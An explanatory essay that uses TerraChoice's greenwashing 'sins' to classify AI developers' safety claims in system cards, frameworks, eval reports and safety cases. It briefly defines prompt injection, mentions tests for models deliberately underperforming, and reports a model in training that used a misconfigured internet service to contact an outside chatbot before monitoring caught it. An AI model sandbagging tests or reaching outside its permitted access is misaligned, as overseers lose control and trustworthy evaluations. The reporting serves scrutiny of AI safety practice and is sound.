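# Typologies of greenwashing and their use for classifying AI safety claims

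## What greenwashing is and what AI developers claim about safety

Greenwashing is misleading people about a company's environmental practices or a product's environmental benefits. Since the early 1990s researchers, and later consultants, have sorted misleading green claims into typologies, which are sets of named categories with rules for deciding which one a case belongs to. Companies that build advanced AI now publish many statements about how safe their systems are. Like shoppers reading a green label, readers of these statements mostly cannot inspect what they describe. That makes the greenwashing typologies an obvious place to look for tools for classifying AI safety claims, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

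The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay, while still a student. According to *What Is Greenwashing?*, an explainer from the US environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, he had visited a hotel in Fiji that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. Washing fewer towels would also save the hotel money, and the hotel, which stood near sensitive island ecosystems, was expanding. The request could be sound advice and still give guests too favorable an impression of the hotel. Much of the later debate about greenwashing concerns statements like this, which are true but incomplete.

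### Two definitions

*The “Six Sins of Greenwashing”* (2007), by the environmental marketing firm TerraChoice, defines greenwashing as misleading consumers about a company's environmental practices or the environmental benefits of a product or service. Under this definition, a true statement counts as greenwashing if it leaves people with a false belief.

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) adopts that wording, crediting TerraChoice, and adds its own definition, under which a company greenwashes when it has poor environmental performance and communicates positively about that performance. A company that advertises a good environmental record is not greenwashing under this second definition.

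The definitions agree in flagrant cases. Volkswagen advertised "clean diesel" cars from 2009. According to NRDC, the US Environmental Protection Agency later discovered that the company had installed software in 11 million vehicles to cheat emissions tests. These vehicles emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen combined poor environmental performance with positive communication, and buyers believed something false as a result.

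TerraChoice counts a "CFC-free" label on a can of shaving gel as greenwashing, even though the label is true, because it presents something every shaving gel has in common as an advantage of this one. Chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, and the law had banned them for almost 30 years when TerraChoice surveyed shops in 2007, so no competing gel contained them either. Delmas and Burbano's second definition, however, requires poor environmental performance, so under it the label would not be greenwashing if the manufacturer had an excellent environmental record.

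The two definitions also disagree in the opposite direction. A heavy polluter that publishes an accurate, properly qualified figure about its one clean factory meets both parts of Delmas and Burbano's definition. Under TerraChoice's definition, the figure would count as greenwashing only if it misled someone. TerraChoice says explicitly that emphasising a single environmental issue is not a fault in itself, but hiding a trade-off is. Delmas and Burbano wanted to explain why companies with bad records speak well of themselves, and their definition suits that purpose better than it suits judging individual claims.

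TerraChoice's definition, which is based on misleading people, has a further advantage for AI because it does not require judging whether a developer's safety performance is "poor." That judgment would need an agreed way to measure safety. Inspectors can measure a car's exhaust emissions, but many of the harms that AI developers write about, such as losing control of a system or helping someone build a novel weapon, are harms they hope to prevent. Developers and their critics often disagree about how likely those harms are. Under TerraChoice's definition, somebody must still judge what an ordinary reader would take a statement to mean, but anyone can read the statement being judged.

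Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Delmas and Burbano list poor communication between departments, organisational inertia and optimism among the causes of greenwashing. Andreas Rasche, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told NRDC that he often sees well-meant programmes fall short because of mismanagement or lack of expertise. Classifying a statement therefore describes how it could mislead without establishing whether anyone meant it to.

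### Where AI developers make safety claims

An AI safety claim is a public statement by an AI developer that a model, a practice or the company itself keeps risk low or reduces it. Such claims appear in everything from long technical reports to slogans. The following examples from developers' own pages show this range. They are ordinary claims, and none was chosen because it misleads.

The most detailed claims are in system cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The Norwegian research institute Simula, in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes them as technical reports on the development, evaluation and deployment of AI systems. One such document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has sections on training, monitoring after launch, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cybersecurity,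 testing by outsiders, and whether the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

AI developers usually give reasons for the claims in their system cards. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic addresses the risk that AI might speed up AI research and writes that "we continue to assess the model's risk as low". Its reasons are that the model remains well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of internal research is in line with current trends. It adds that external testing by the evaluator METR produced consistent findings. In the same passage, Anthropic is less reassuring about weapons, judging that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts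 needed to make a novel one.

Frontier safety frameworks are rules that a developer publishes about which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI also keeps an older document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which it says includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". To check this safety claim, a reader would have to compare the two documents. OpenAI notes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that the two may define catastrophic risk differently and that the older one does not depend on the same legal thresholds of computing power.

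Benchmark results are much narrower claims. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection test from Gray Swan, an outside organisation. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will obey them. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 performed about as well as two of the company's other models against malicious attacks in general, and scored between them on coding and computer-use safety tests.

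A public pledge concerns the future, so nobody can call it true or false on the day a company makes it. OpenAI promises on a policy page to work with other leading developers on shared standards, "with or without government support". The voluntary effort is to begin now, but the promise sets no date by which a standard should exist, and readers would have to decide what counts as keeping the promise before they could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

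Executives make claims about their companies' character in essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes: "We have tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit." The word "tried" makes this claim very hard to refute. He then argues that fully addressing the risks takes still more prudence, and that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), presents voluntary actions by Anthropic alongside proposals for legislation. Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about a company's disposition, because readers can look for evidence that each action happened.

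Slogans are the shortest form of safety claim. Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly* is a web page whose title is a claim, and the text below it promises AI experiences that "put safety first". Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post on Google's blog, has a similar title, but Google published its safety report on the model in the same month. The title counts as a bare assertion unless the reader treats the report as part of the claim. TerraChoice faced the same question with shampoo bottles and decided to count evidence on the product's website as well as evidence in the shop.

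### Safetywashing and AI washing

Safetywashing is a critics' term for making an AI company, model or research result look safer, or more useful for safety, than it is. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the internet forum LessWrong, proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, though one commenter remembered often hearing it in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics. The post's example is a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The company argued, as the post reconstructs it, that the work would gather feedback about what people want, and that people often wish AI systems could act for them more easily. The author guessed that the project did more harm than good, but had spoken to nobody at the company and knew its plans only from its website.

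The post returns to the example of hotel towel signs. Its author guesses that the signs do a little good on balance and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. So a claim can be safetywashing even when it has some real safety work behind it.

AI washing, by contrast, means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what it can do. A firm that sells a fixed list of rules as "AI-powered" is AI washing, but it has made no claim about safety. AI washing makes a product look more capable than it is, whereas a developer who wanted a model to look safe could understate its abilities, because a weaker model can do less damage. This is why low capability appears as a ground for low risk in a document like the Fable 5.1 card, and why outside testing of capability matters there. Warnings make the distinction somewhat less clear, since anyone who calls a system dangerous also calls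 it powerful. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's public work on AI risk has brought accusations of hype.

### Why sort claims into types

*Safetywashing* argues that a good name for something makes it easier to notice and therefore easier to avoid. But when a single word covers every fault, a developer accused of safetywashing does not know which charge to answer, and a bystander does not know what to look up.

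Finer categories help because each can have its own question. TerraChoice attached a question to each of its "sins" (six in 2007, seven in a later edition). If a claim covers only one environmental issue, the shopper should ask about the others. Paper from a sustainably managed forest, for example, still has to be processed in a mill and transported by lorry. If a claim might be irrelevant, the shopper should ask whether every other product in the category could make it too. If a claim that mentions a certificate might be false, checking the certifier's public list usually settles it.

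The types of greenwashing can also help readers work out what evidence they need to assess an AI safety claim, such as Anthropic's prompt-injection result. A reader who suspects that the claim is false needs Gray Swan's own scores. One who accepts the score but thinks it too narrow needs the results of other security tests, some of which Anthropic printed in the same paragraph. A reader who thinks the record means little because rival models do nearly as well needs the rivals' scores.

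There is some evidence that people find such a scheme useful. In its follow-up report, *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* (2009), TerraChoice says that consumers, journalists, marketers, policymakers and activists had used the original six sins to analyse environmental claims. But this is the firm's account of its own product, and a popular scheme can still classify claims badly. A harder problem, raised by a commenter on *Safetywashing*, is that both cynics and wishful thinkers adjust what they say once an audience has learned what to look for. A published list of faults can then serve as a guide to technically avoiding each one.

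Categories built for shaving gel and copy paper may or may not do this work for AI. Four tests help to tell which of them do:

1. The category fits AI statements without a new definition. Reading "developer" for "manufacturer" is harmless. If a central term needs replacing, as "poor environmental performance" does, the result is a new category under an old name, and the findings about the old one do not automatically carry over.
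2. An outsider can apply it using public information. TerraChoice's researchers worked from packaging, shops and websites. A statement about a developer's internal practices may concern facts that only its staff can see, and then even a category as clear as "false" is no use to anyone else.
3. It is plain from the category what evidence would settle the matter. "Irrelevant" passes easily, because a look at competing products decides it. A category that amounts to "sounds too good" gives the developer nothing to produce in its defence.
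4. Two readers who work separately would choose the same category. Researchers call this coder agreement. One careful reader might file the Gray Swan sentence under narrow claims, while another might find no fault in it, given the plainer results alongside. If readers often split like that, the label depends as much on who is reading as on what the developer wrote.

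## TerraChoice's seven sins and how they were counted

TerraChoice based the best-known typology of greenwashing, its list of "sins", on surveys of products in shops that it published in 2007, 2009 and 2010. Its researchers collected environmental claims, picked out the ones they judged false or misleading, and then named the patterns they found, rather than starting with a theory of how statements mislead. The list therefore describes what one firm found on household goods, mostly in North America, which helps to explain why some categories overlap and why the firm added another in 2009.

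### The definitions

A claim commits the sin of the hidden trade-off when it suggests that a product is green because of one attribute, or an unreasonably narrow set of them, and ignores other environmental issues that may matter as much or more. Such claims are usually true. TerraChoice gives the example of printers and copiers whose makers advertise energy efficiency but don't mention hazardous materials, indoor air quality or whether the machine takes recycled paper.

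The sin of no proof covers any claim, even a true one, that a shopper cannot confirm from easily accessible information or a reliable outside certificate. A common example is paper towels that claim recycled content without evidence. TerraChoice accepts a label that gives only a web address or free phone number leading to the evidence.

A vague claim is so broad or poorly defined that the intended buyer is likely to misunderstand it. TerraChoice found garden insecticides labelled "chemical-free", although every substance, including water, is a chemical. It also found kitchen wax paper labelled "recycled content" without saying how much, and asked whether 0.1% would qualify. Shoppers can check whether the claim's meaning is specific and self-evident or, if not, whether the maker explains it.

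An irrelevant claim may be true but does not help anyone choose the greener product. Besides CFC-free shaving gel, the researchers found the claim on oven cleaner, lubricant and insecticide. TerraChoice tells shoppers to ask whether someone could make the same claim about every rival product, but it tells manufacturers not to claim a benefit that "all or most" of their competitors share. A claim that nine in ten rivals could make is therefore irrelevant only by the manufacturers' rule.

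The sin of the lesser of two evils is making a claim that may be true within a product category but distracts buyers from the greater harm of the whole category. Organic cigarettes are the standard example. TerraChoice suggests that shoppers ask whether the seller is trying to make them feel green about a product category of doubtful environmental value. The answer can depend on the buyer's needs. TerraChoice says that some farms need commercial insecticides and that choosing the greenest one is essential for them, but that many lawns don't need insecticides.

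Fibbing means making a false claim. One dishwasher detergent advertised "100% recycled paper" packaging but came in a plastic container. Shoppers should check whether the claim is true.

The sin of worshiping false labels first appeared in TerraChoice's *Environmental Claims in Consumer Markets* (2009), the summary report of its second survey. The sin covers products whose words or images falsely suggest that an outside body has endorsed them. One American brand of aluminium foil, for example, carried an image resembling a certificate, with the name of the company's own environmental programme. Scot Case, the TerraChoice vice-president who headed the study, told the writer of a critical column, also called *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing*, that his test for a legitimate label was whether a consumer can find out exactly what it means.

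### How the 2007 survey worked

In spring 2007 TerraChoice sent teams into six large stores to record every environmental claim they saw on a product. For each claim they noted the product, the nature of the claim, any supporting information and any references to further information. The firm then compared the claims with guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Environmental Protection Agency, Consumers Union and Canada's consumer affairs office. The six original sins are the patterns it saw among the claims that failed to meet this guidance.

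The teams recorded 1,753 claims on 1,018 products, and only one product passed. Case told the journalist Makower, in *Renouncing the Six Sins of Greenwashing*, that he and his colleagues "immediately panicked" and wondered whether they were being much too strict. They reviewed the standard and kept it, reasoning that many earlier studies had described the information consumers need to make an educated choice.

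The finding that 99 percent of surveyed products made misleading claims may not hold for green products in general, because the teams recorded everything they found in six stores that the firm had picked. The press release, PR Newswire's *New Study Finds Misleading Green Claims in 99 Percent of Products Surveyed* (2007), nevertheless described the products as "randomly surveyed". Academic studies of green advertisements have found far smaller shares of misleading claims.

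TerraChoice's published method also does not include asking shoppers what they thought a label meant. When the firm decided that buyers were likely to misunderstand a claim, it relied on its own judgment and on official guidance. For vague words, there is better evidence in the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2010), a proposed revision of its advice to advertisers that draws on a survey of 3,777 people from the summer of 2009. The FTC concluded that people are likely to read an unexplained "eco-friendly" as a promise of specific and far-reaching benefits that few, if any, products provide. It warned that a seal with no stated basis probably makes the same promise. The survey also indicated that marketers may be able to prevent the misunderstanding by naming the specific benefit, which supports TerraChoice's decision to excuse a vague term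 when the maker explains it.

### The 2007 arithmetic

TerraChoice gave a count and a percentage for each sin. It described the counts as numbers of products, but the percentages match the counts only as shares of the total number of claims.

| Sin | Count | Share of 1,753 claims | Share of 1,018 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trade-off | 998 | 57% | 98% |
| No proof | 454 | 26% | 45% |
| Vagueness | 196 | 11% | 19% |
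| Irrelevance | 78 | 4% | 8% |
| Lesser of two evils | 17 | 1% | 2% |
| Fibbing | 10 | 0.6% | 1% |
| Total | 1,753 | 100% | 172% |

The counts add up to 1,753, the total number of claims, which suggests that TerraChoice assigned exactly one sin to every claim. That is hard to reconcile with the one product that TerraChoice passed, a Canadian retailer's own-brand paper item. The item was in the survey because it carried at least one environmental claim, so at most 1,752 claims can have been at fault.

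One stray claim makes no difference to the percentages, but the exact total implies that no product combined sound claims with faulty ones. Yet when Case explained the high failure rate in the 2009 survey, he said that many products carried specific, legitimate claims but spoiled them with an outrageous one. His example was a product labeled as having 30% recycled content, which he called a good, simple claim, and then also labeled as the greenest ever made.

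The hidden trade-off category is broad, which may explain why no claims were left over in 2007. Its 2007 definition covers a product presented as green on the basis of a single attribute, and a specific claim nearly always concerns one attribute, such as recycled content or energy use. An analyst applying the definition generously could place almost any precise claim there and put the imprecise ones under vagueness. An analyst has to know how the product performs on the issues its label does not mention to tell a hidden trade-off from an acceptable emphasis on one issue.

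Assigning each claim a single sin also means choosing one when two would fit. TerraChoice's report lists shampoos that claimed to be "certified organic", but for which the researchers could find no certification, as examples of fibbing. The press release uses shampoos with the same claim and no verifiable certification as examples of no proof. The choice matters to the manufacturer because fibbing means making a false claim, while no proof means only that evidence is missing. Since TerraChoice itself put the same kind of claim in both categories, outside readers are likely to disagree about where it belongs.

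### The surveys of 2009 and 2010

For the 2009 report, researchers visited stores in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia and recorded 3,872 products. The figures usually quoted cover only the North American products. The third survey, TerraChoice's *The Sins of Greenwashing* (2010), focused on home and family products in the United States and Canada.

| North American results | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 |
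|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | 6 | 24 | 34 |
| Products | 1,018 | 2,219 | 5,296 |
| Claims | 1,753 | 4,996 | 12,061 |
| Claims per product | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Products with at least one sin | all but 1 | over 98% | over 95% |
| Products with none | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.4% |

Each failure rate is the share of products with at least one faulty claim, so a rate of 95% does not mean that 95% of claims were misleading. A label with several claims has more chances to fail than a label with one.

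The later reports also count more than one sin per product. In 2009, for example, TerraChoice counted a certificate-like "CFC-free" image on air fresheners as both a false label and an irrelevant claim. In 2010 it found no proof on 70.1% of products, vagueness on 67.3%, false labels on 30.9% and hidden trade-offs on 27.4%. These four shares alone add up to 195.7%, so the average product committed about two sins. The 2010 percentages are not comparable with those from 2007, which are shares of claims and assign each claim only one sin. The difference between 26% for no proof in 2007 and 70.1% in 2010 therefore does not show that the sin became more common.

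The share of products with a hidden trade-off fell from 71.3% in 2009 to 27.4% in 2010. TerraChoice acknowledged that this was at least partly because it had defined and applied the sin differently, but the printed definition is the same in both reports. The change was in the analysts' working rules, which readers cannot see, so anyone repeating the count would not know which version of the rules to use.

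That change may also account for some of the improvement that TerraChoice reported in 2010. A product counts as clean only if it avoids all seven sins, so if analysts become more lenient about one sin, the number of clean products can rise without any manufacturer changing a label. TerraChoice wrote that the clean share appeared to have doubled in each of the last two years, but its own counts show a rise of about elevenfold and then about fourfold. The mix of shops also changed. The earlier surveys covered only "big box" stores, and in 2010 the firm added specialist shops and boutiques that say they sell only greener products. In the green boutiques, 0.5% of products were clean, against 5.6% in the big stores.

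In a smaller inconsistency, the 2010 report gives two sets of figures for the share of products with false labels. On one page it rises from 23.3% to 30.9%, and on another from 26.8% to more than 32%. The report does not explain the difference.

TerraChoice tightened its procedure in 2010. Two analysts assessed each product independently, the project lead settled their disagreements, and the principal researcher checked a random 5% of the results. This is close to what a test of coder agreement requires, but the firm did not publish how often the analysts disagreed. That figure would have shown whether the definitions alone lead people to the same answer.

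### How rare were outright falsehoods?

Fibbing was the rarest sin, accounting for 10 of the 1,753 claims in 2007, and TerraChoice still described it as the least frequent in 2010. Scott McDougall, the firm's president, said in Trellis' *Greenwash-Free Products More than Double in Latest 'Sins' Report* that most greenwashing is exaggeration rather than falsehood. He advised shoppers to keep buying such products if nothing better was available, because they were probably greener than the alternatives, though less green than claimed.

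The low count for fibbing is better read as a minimum. TerraChoice admits that fibbing can be hard to detect, and most of the cases it found involved certificates, which are easy to check. A false figure for recycled content is much harder to expose in a shop. If the maker offers no evidence for the figure, TerraChoice counts the claim under "no proof", so some of the 454 claims in that category may have been false.

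This uncertain group can be large, as it was among baby products. By 2010, 44% of the "green" baby products in the survey carried a claim to be free of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics, or a similar claim. McDougall said his firm could not find any that gave evidence. He suggested that companies at least publish whatever internal documents had made them confident enough to print the claim, and did not insist on an outside certificate.

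### What TerraChoice sold

TerraChoice earned money from companies that make green claims. It sold marketing advice and ran EcoLogo, one of the labels its reports recommend. The Canadian government founded the label in 1988. According to the OECD, TerraChoice had run the programme since 1995 under a licence from Canada's environment ministry. Manufacturers signed licence agreements with TerraChoice and paid an annual fee based on sales of the certified product, up to 10,000 Canadian dollars per agreement in the mid-1990s. Testing cost extra.

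The 2007 report's first advice to consumers is to look for eco-labels from a qualified and independent third party, and it names EcoLogo and Green Seal, an American label. The press release invites manufacturers to request an EcoLogo assessment to find out whether their claims fall under one of the sins. Case was both vice-president of TerraChoice and executive director of the EcoLogo programme, according to the witness list for a congressional hearing on green marketing in Hill Heat's *It's Too Easy Being Green* (2009).

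UL (2010), a large product-testing and certification group also known as Underwriters Laboratories, announced in August 2010 that its affiliate ULC Standards had bought a majority of TerraChoice. TerraChoice published its third report under the new owner. It decided which labels were false using its own list of 24 that it considered legitimate, which included EcoLogo and two verification services that UL sold. UL still offers the seven sins as a learning tool for consumers, and the definitions in its *Sins of Greenwashing* differ little from the originals.

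One finding from 2010 suited TerraChoice's interests as a certifier. More than 30% of products with an EcoLogo, Green Seal or Nordic Swan label were free of sins, compared with 4.4% of products overall. Part of that gap follows from the method, because a certificate could clear a claim of a sin if it verified the claimed attribute. The finding also reflects poorly on the labels, which were the ones TerraChoice rated most highly, since up to 70% of products carrying them still had at least one sin.

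TerraChoice's commercial interest matters more because the firm named no products, so outsiders could not check its results. Trellis' *Is TerraChoice Greenwashing?*, a column on a sustainability news site that disclosed its own partnership with part of UL, applied the firm's categories to its report and concluded that the report committed the sin of no proof, among others. McDougall replied that naming companies would distract from the lessons and encourage a "witch hunt", and that identifying culprits was a job for others, such as the FTC. That is a reason to withhold brand names, but it does not explain why the firm could not publish the wording of the claims without the names, which would have let other people classify them again.

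### The charge of perfectionism

In its first report and again in 2009, TerraChoice addressed the possible complaint that its standard was too high because almost every product failed it. It said that no product is perfectly green, so companies may fairly market a better product as "greener", and that environmental progress happens in steps that deserve encouragement. Case added that the researchers had judged only the claims and had not tried to measure how green a product was. A mediocre product with a precise, documented label can therefore pass when an excellent one with a careless slogan fails.

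This is a good answer under the written rules but a less convincing defence of the numbers, because a company that reports one improvement is usually reporting one attribute, and in 2009 TerraChoice found hidden trade-offs on 71.3% of products. The sharp fall a year later suggests that its analysts had judged such claims more harshly than they later thought right.

Makower raised a different objection. He reserved "greenwashing" for intentional misrepresentation, and thought much of what TerraChoice had found was sloppiness by marketers whose products might deserve some credit. TerraChoice's definition does not depend on intention, so the dispute is partly about what the word means. But "sin" is a strong word for a missing web address, and a shopper who reads that TerraChoice found sins in 98% of products will probably imagine something worse.

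Critics used the household-goods company SC Johnson as their test case. Since 2001, it had used its own rating system, Greenlist, to reduce toxic ingredients, and the system had won a Presidential Green Chemistry Award. No outside body had certified the Greenlist label, and the columnist assumed in 2009 that TerraChoice counted it as a sin. Case called Greenlist "a wonderful program" but relied on his test of whether a consumer can find out what the label means. The columnist found an explanation on SC Johnson's website with a ten-second search.

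## AI safety claims that are unproven, vague, false or wrongly endorsed

Four of TerraChoice's sins are defects in the claim itself: no proof, vagueness, fibbing and worshiping false labels. A shopper can often identify one from a missing web address or an empty phrase. AI developers publish much more about their models than paper towel makers do about recycled content, so readers have the harder task of working out whether the published material supports the claim.

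### No proof

System cards usually report test results and a conclusion about risk, but critics complain that developers do not explain how they reached the conclusion from the results.

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website about what AI companies do for safety, looked for that explanation in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The verdict is in the title of the resulting article, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. ("Eval" is short for evaluation, here a test of what a model can do.)

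One of the claims concerned o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implies that they could not yet do so. Of the four tests OpenAI reported, o3 did well on one that the company described as close to saturation, meaning nearly too easy to separate strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to point towards dangerous capabilities and certainly did not rule them out. OpenAI had not explained how it reached its conclusion or what result would have changed it.

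This claim fits "no proof" because readers cannot derive the conclusion from the numbers, even if they accept every one. In OpenAI's defence, "on the cusp" is a warning. The company also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its own use, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Publishing the thresholds for these four tests would let readers see how close o3 had come to them.

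Google DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing but reported scores only for six multiple-choice tests, alongside other Gemini models' scores. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Google's statement may well have been right, since answering multiple-choice questions better than an expert is very different from making a weapon, but Google did not explain why such high scores were compatible with its statement.

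Reed and colleagues checked the three companies' reports against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist to help outsiders judge tests of chemical and biological capability. Tegan McCaslin and others wrote it in consultation with experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria are in six groups and cover matters such as the threat a test is relevant to, how the answers were graded and how the developer interpreted the results. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives for human and automatic graders.

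Two authors separately scored most of the tests, marking each criterion satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle their differences, by majority vote in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for comment. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's met at most 5 of 19. Combining the best treatment of each criterion across the three reports raises the total to 16 of 23, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

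None of the reports met the other seven criteria. One of these requires the developer to say what results would have led it to a different conclusion, and Stein-Perlman found the same gap. Anthropic had published thresholds for many of its individual tests, which Reed and colleagues call informative. But Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined its conclusion, and thought two of them absurd.

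Neither review is strong evidence about the system cards of late 2026. Reed and colleagues examined three reports from a single spring, on models that newer ones have since replaced, and they had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They chose companies that were already among the most open. Their checklist covers only benchmarks, so a developer gets no credit for trials with human participants or for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The checklist also mainly measures disclosure, so a developer could score well and still draw a conclusion that its results do not support.

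Stein-Perlman also doubted some of the scores because of poor elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it suitable tools or several attempts. Developers can cite low capability as evidence of low risk, so poor elicitation makes their results more reassuring. On part of a benchmark for AI research, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while the outside evaluator METR had earlier got 0.51 from it. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts per task and got about 0.72. AI Lab Watch calls its examples cherry-picked, because there is too little public information for a systematic check. They show how much a score can change, but not how often developers make serious elicitation errors.

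### Absent, late and withheld evidence

Developers may lack public proof for quite different reasons, and a classifier who lumps them together will treat careful developers unfairly.

Some claims are unproven because the developer leaves out the evidence. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named two kinds of hacking exercise as key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. For one kind, it reported that the model solved the only easy exercise and one of three medium ones. For the other, it wrote only that Opus 4 had "achieved generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three exercises. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4's results must have been high, yet Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous capabilities. With the missing scores and a sentence on why they were acceptable, readers could tell whether that conclusion was reasonable.

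A safety claim can also be unproven because its evidence arrives late. If a developer releases a model in March and its system card in April, its safety claims are unproven for a month, even if the card is excellent. TerraChoice judged a claim by what a shopper could find at the time, and the same rule is easy to apply to AI. Anyone applying it should also consider what the developer could have known. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of practical virology, using a version in which each question has one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, which gave readers reason to doubt that the earlier equal scores meant o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation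 that SecureBio had not yet published, but it could have said more about how its choice of format might affect the result.

Developers sometimes withhold evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. When a report said it had left out details because they were sensitive, Reed and colleagues counted the requirement as met if a third party had attested to the missing material. TerraChoice similarly accepted a reliable outside certificate in place of evidence on the package. If nobody outside the company has seen the material, readers have to rely on the developer's word, even when it has a good reason for secrecy.

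Developers also need not keep every test question secret. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these required recall or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the most sensitive words removed, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI had done in a 2024 study. A single question would reveal little and would barely affect the test if it later appeared in a model's training data. Reed and colleagues also recognise that developers may keep their elicitation methods secret because they are commercially valuable. An outside attestation would work in that case too, but the developer should not then say it withheld the methods for security.

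### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to supply the reasoning that Stein-Perlman found missing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as an explicit, structured argument that a system is safe enough, like those common in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case assesses one system, whereas a frontier safety framework sets policy for a whole organisation. A developer could use a safety case to explain how it had followed its framework, including the parts that call for judgment.

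In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trials and scores. Ideally, this documentation would rise to the level of a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation is difficult. The company presents this as a goal and carefully avoids claiming that it already has aviation-grade arguments for its models, so a reader who infers that it does has misread the proposal.

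OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarises it in detail. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also says which safeguards it relies on at each stage. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm.

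These claims are more specific than those that Stein-Perlman criticised, and some come with evidence. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. It also reports that on 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured internet service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35 seconds excludes the time people need to decide, and readers know how long that can be only because OpenAI also published the unflattering figures. An outside assessor could test the 35-second claim with an unannounced drill.

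Safety reviews and safety cases provide the missing proof only to people who can read them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends safety cases for a developer's own decisions and for regulators, and neither use requires publication. A developer that said it had an excellent safety case but showed it to nobody outside the company would still be making a claim without proof.

### Vagueness

The word "safe" is an obvious candidate for TerraChoice's category of vague claims. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use it. They searched each company's website for "safety" and six related words, such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and gathered 75 relevant documents by July 2025. Two of them developed a list of codes and tested it independently on small samples, and one of the two then coded all 75 documents.

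They found that the companies present safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but leave unclear who must answer for actual harm. The companies also describe safety as never finished. Anthropic calls its approach "still evolving", and OpenAI writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". This is a fair point, since people do use AI systems in ways that nobody predicted. But a company that promises only to keep adapting can later do almost anything without breaking its promise.

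The collection includes the sentence "OpenAI is committed to keeping powerful AI safe and broadly beneficial". It fits the vague category well, because a reader cannot tell which harms it covers, how much risk would still count as safe or who would decide. OpenAI's statement that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned" before release is harder to classify. The six months are specific, but they measure effort rather than safety. "Safer" gives no amount, like "recycled content" on wax paper, so before calling the sentence vague a classifier would have to look for figures comparing GPT-4 before and after the work.

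Unlike the Federal Trade Commission in its work on "eco-friendly", De and colleagues did not ask readers what they took these statements to mean, so their study does not show that anyone misunderstood them. They also use an unusually broad idea of safety that covers inclusion, equitable access and transparency. Some of the 75 documents would be irrelevant to someone who uses "safety" to mean only freedom from physical harm.

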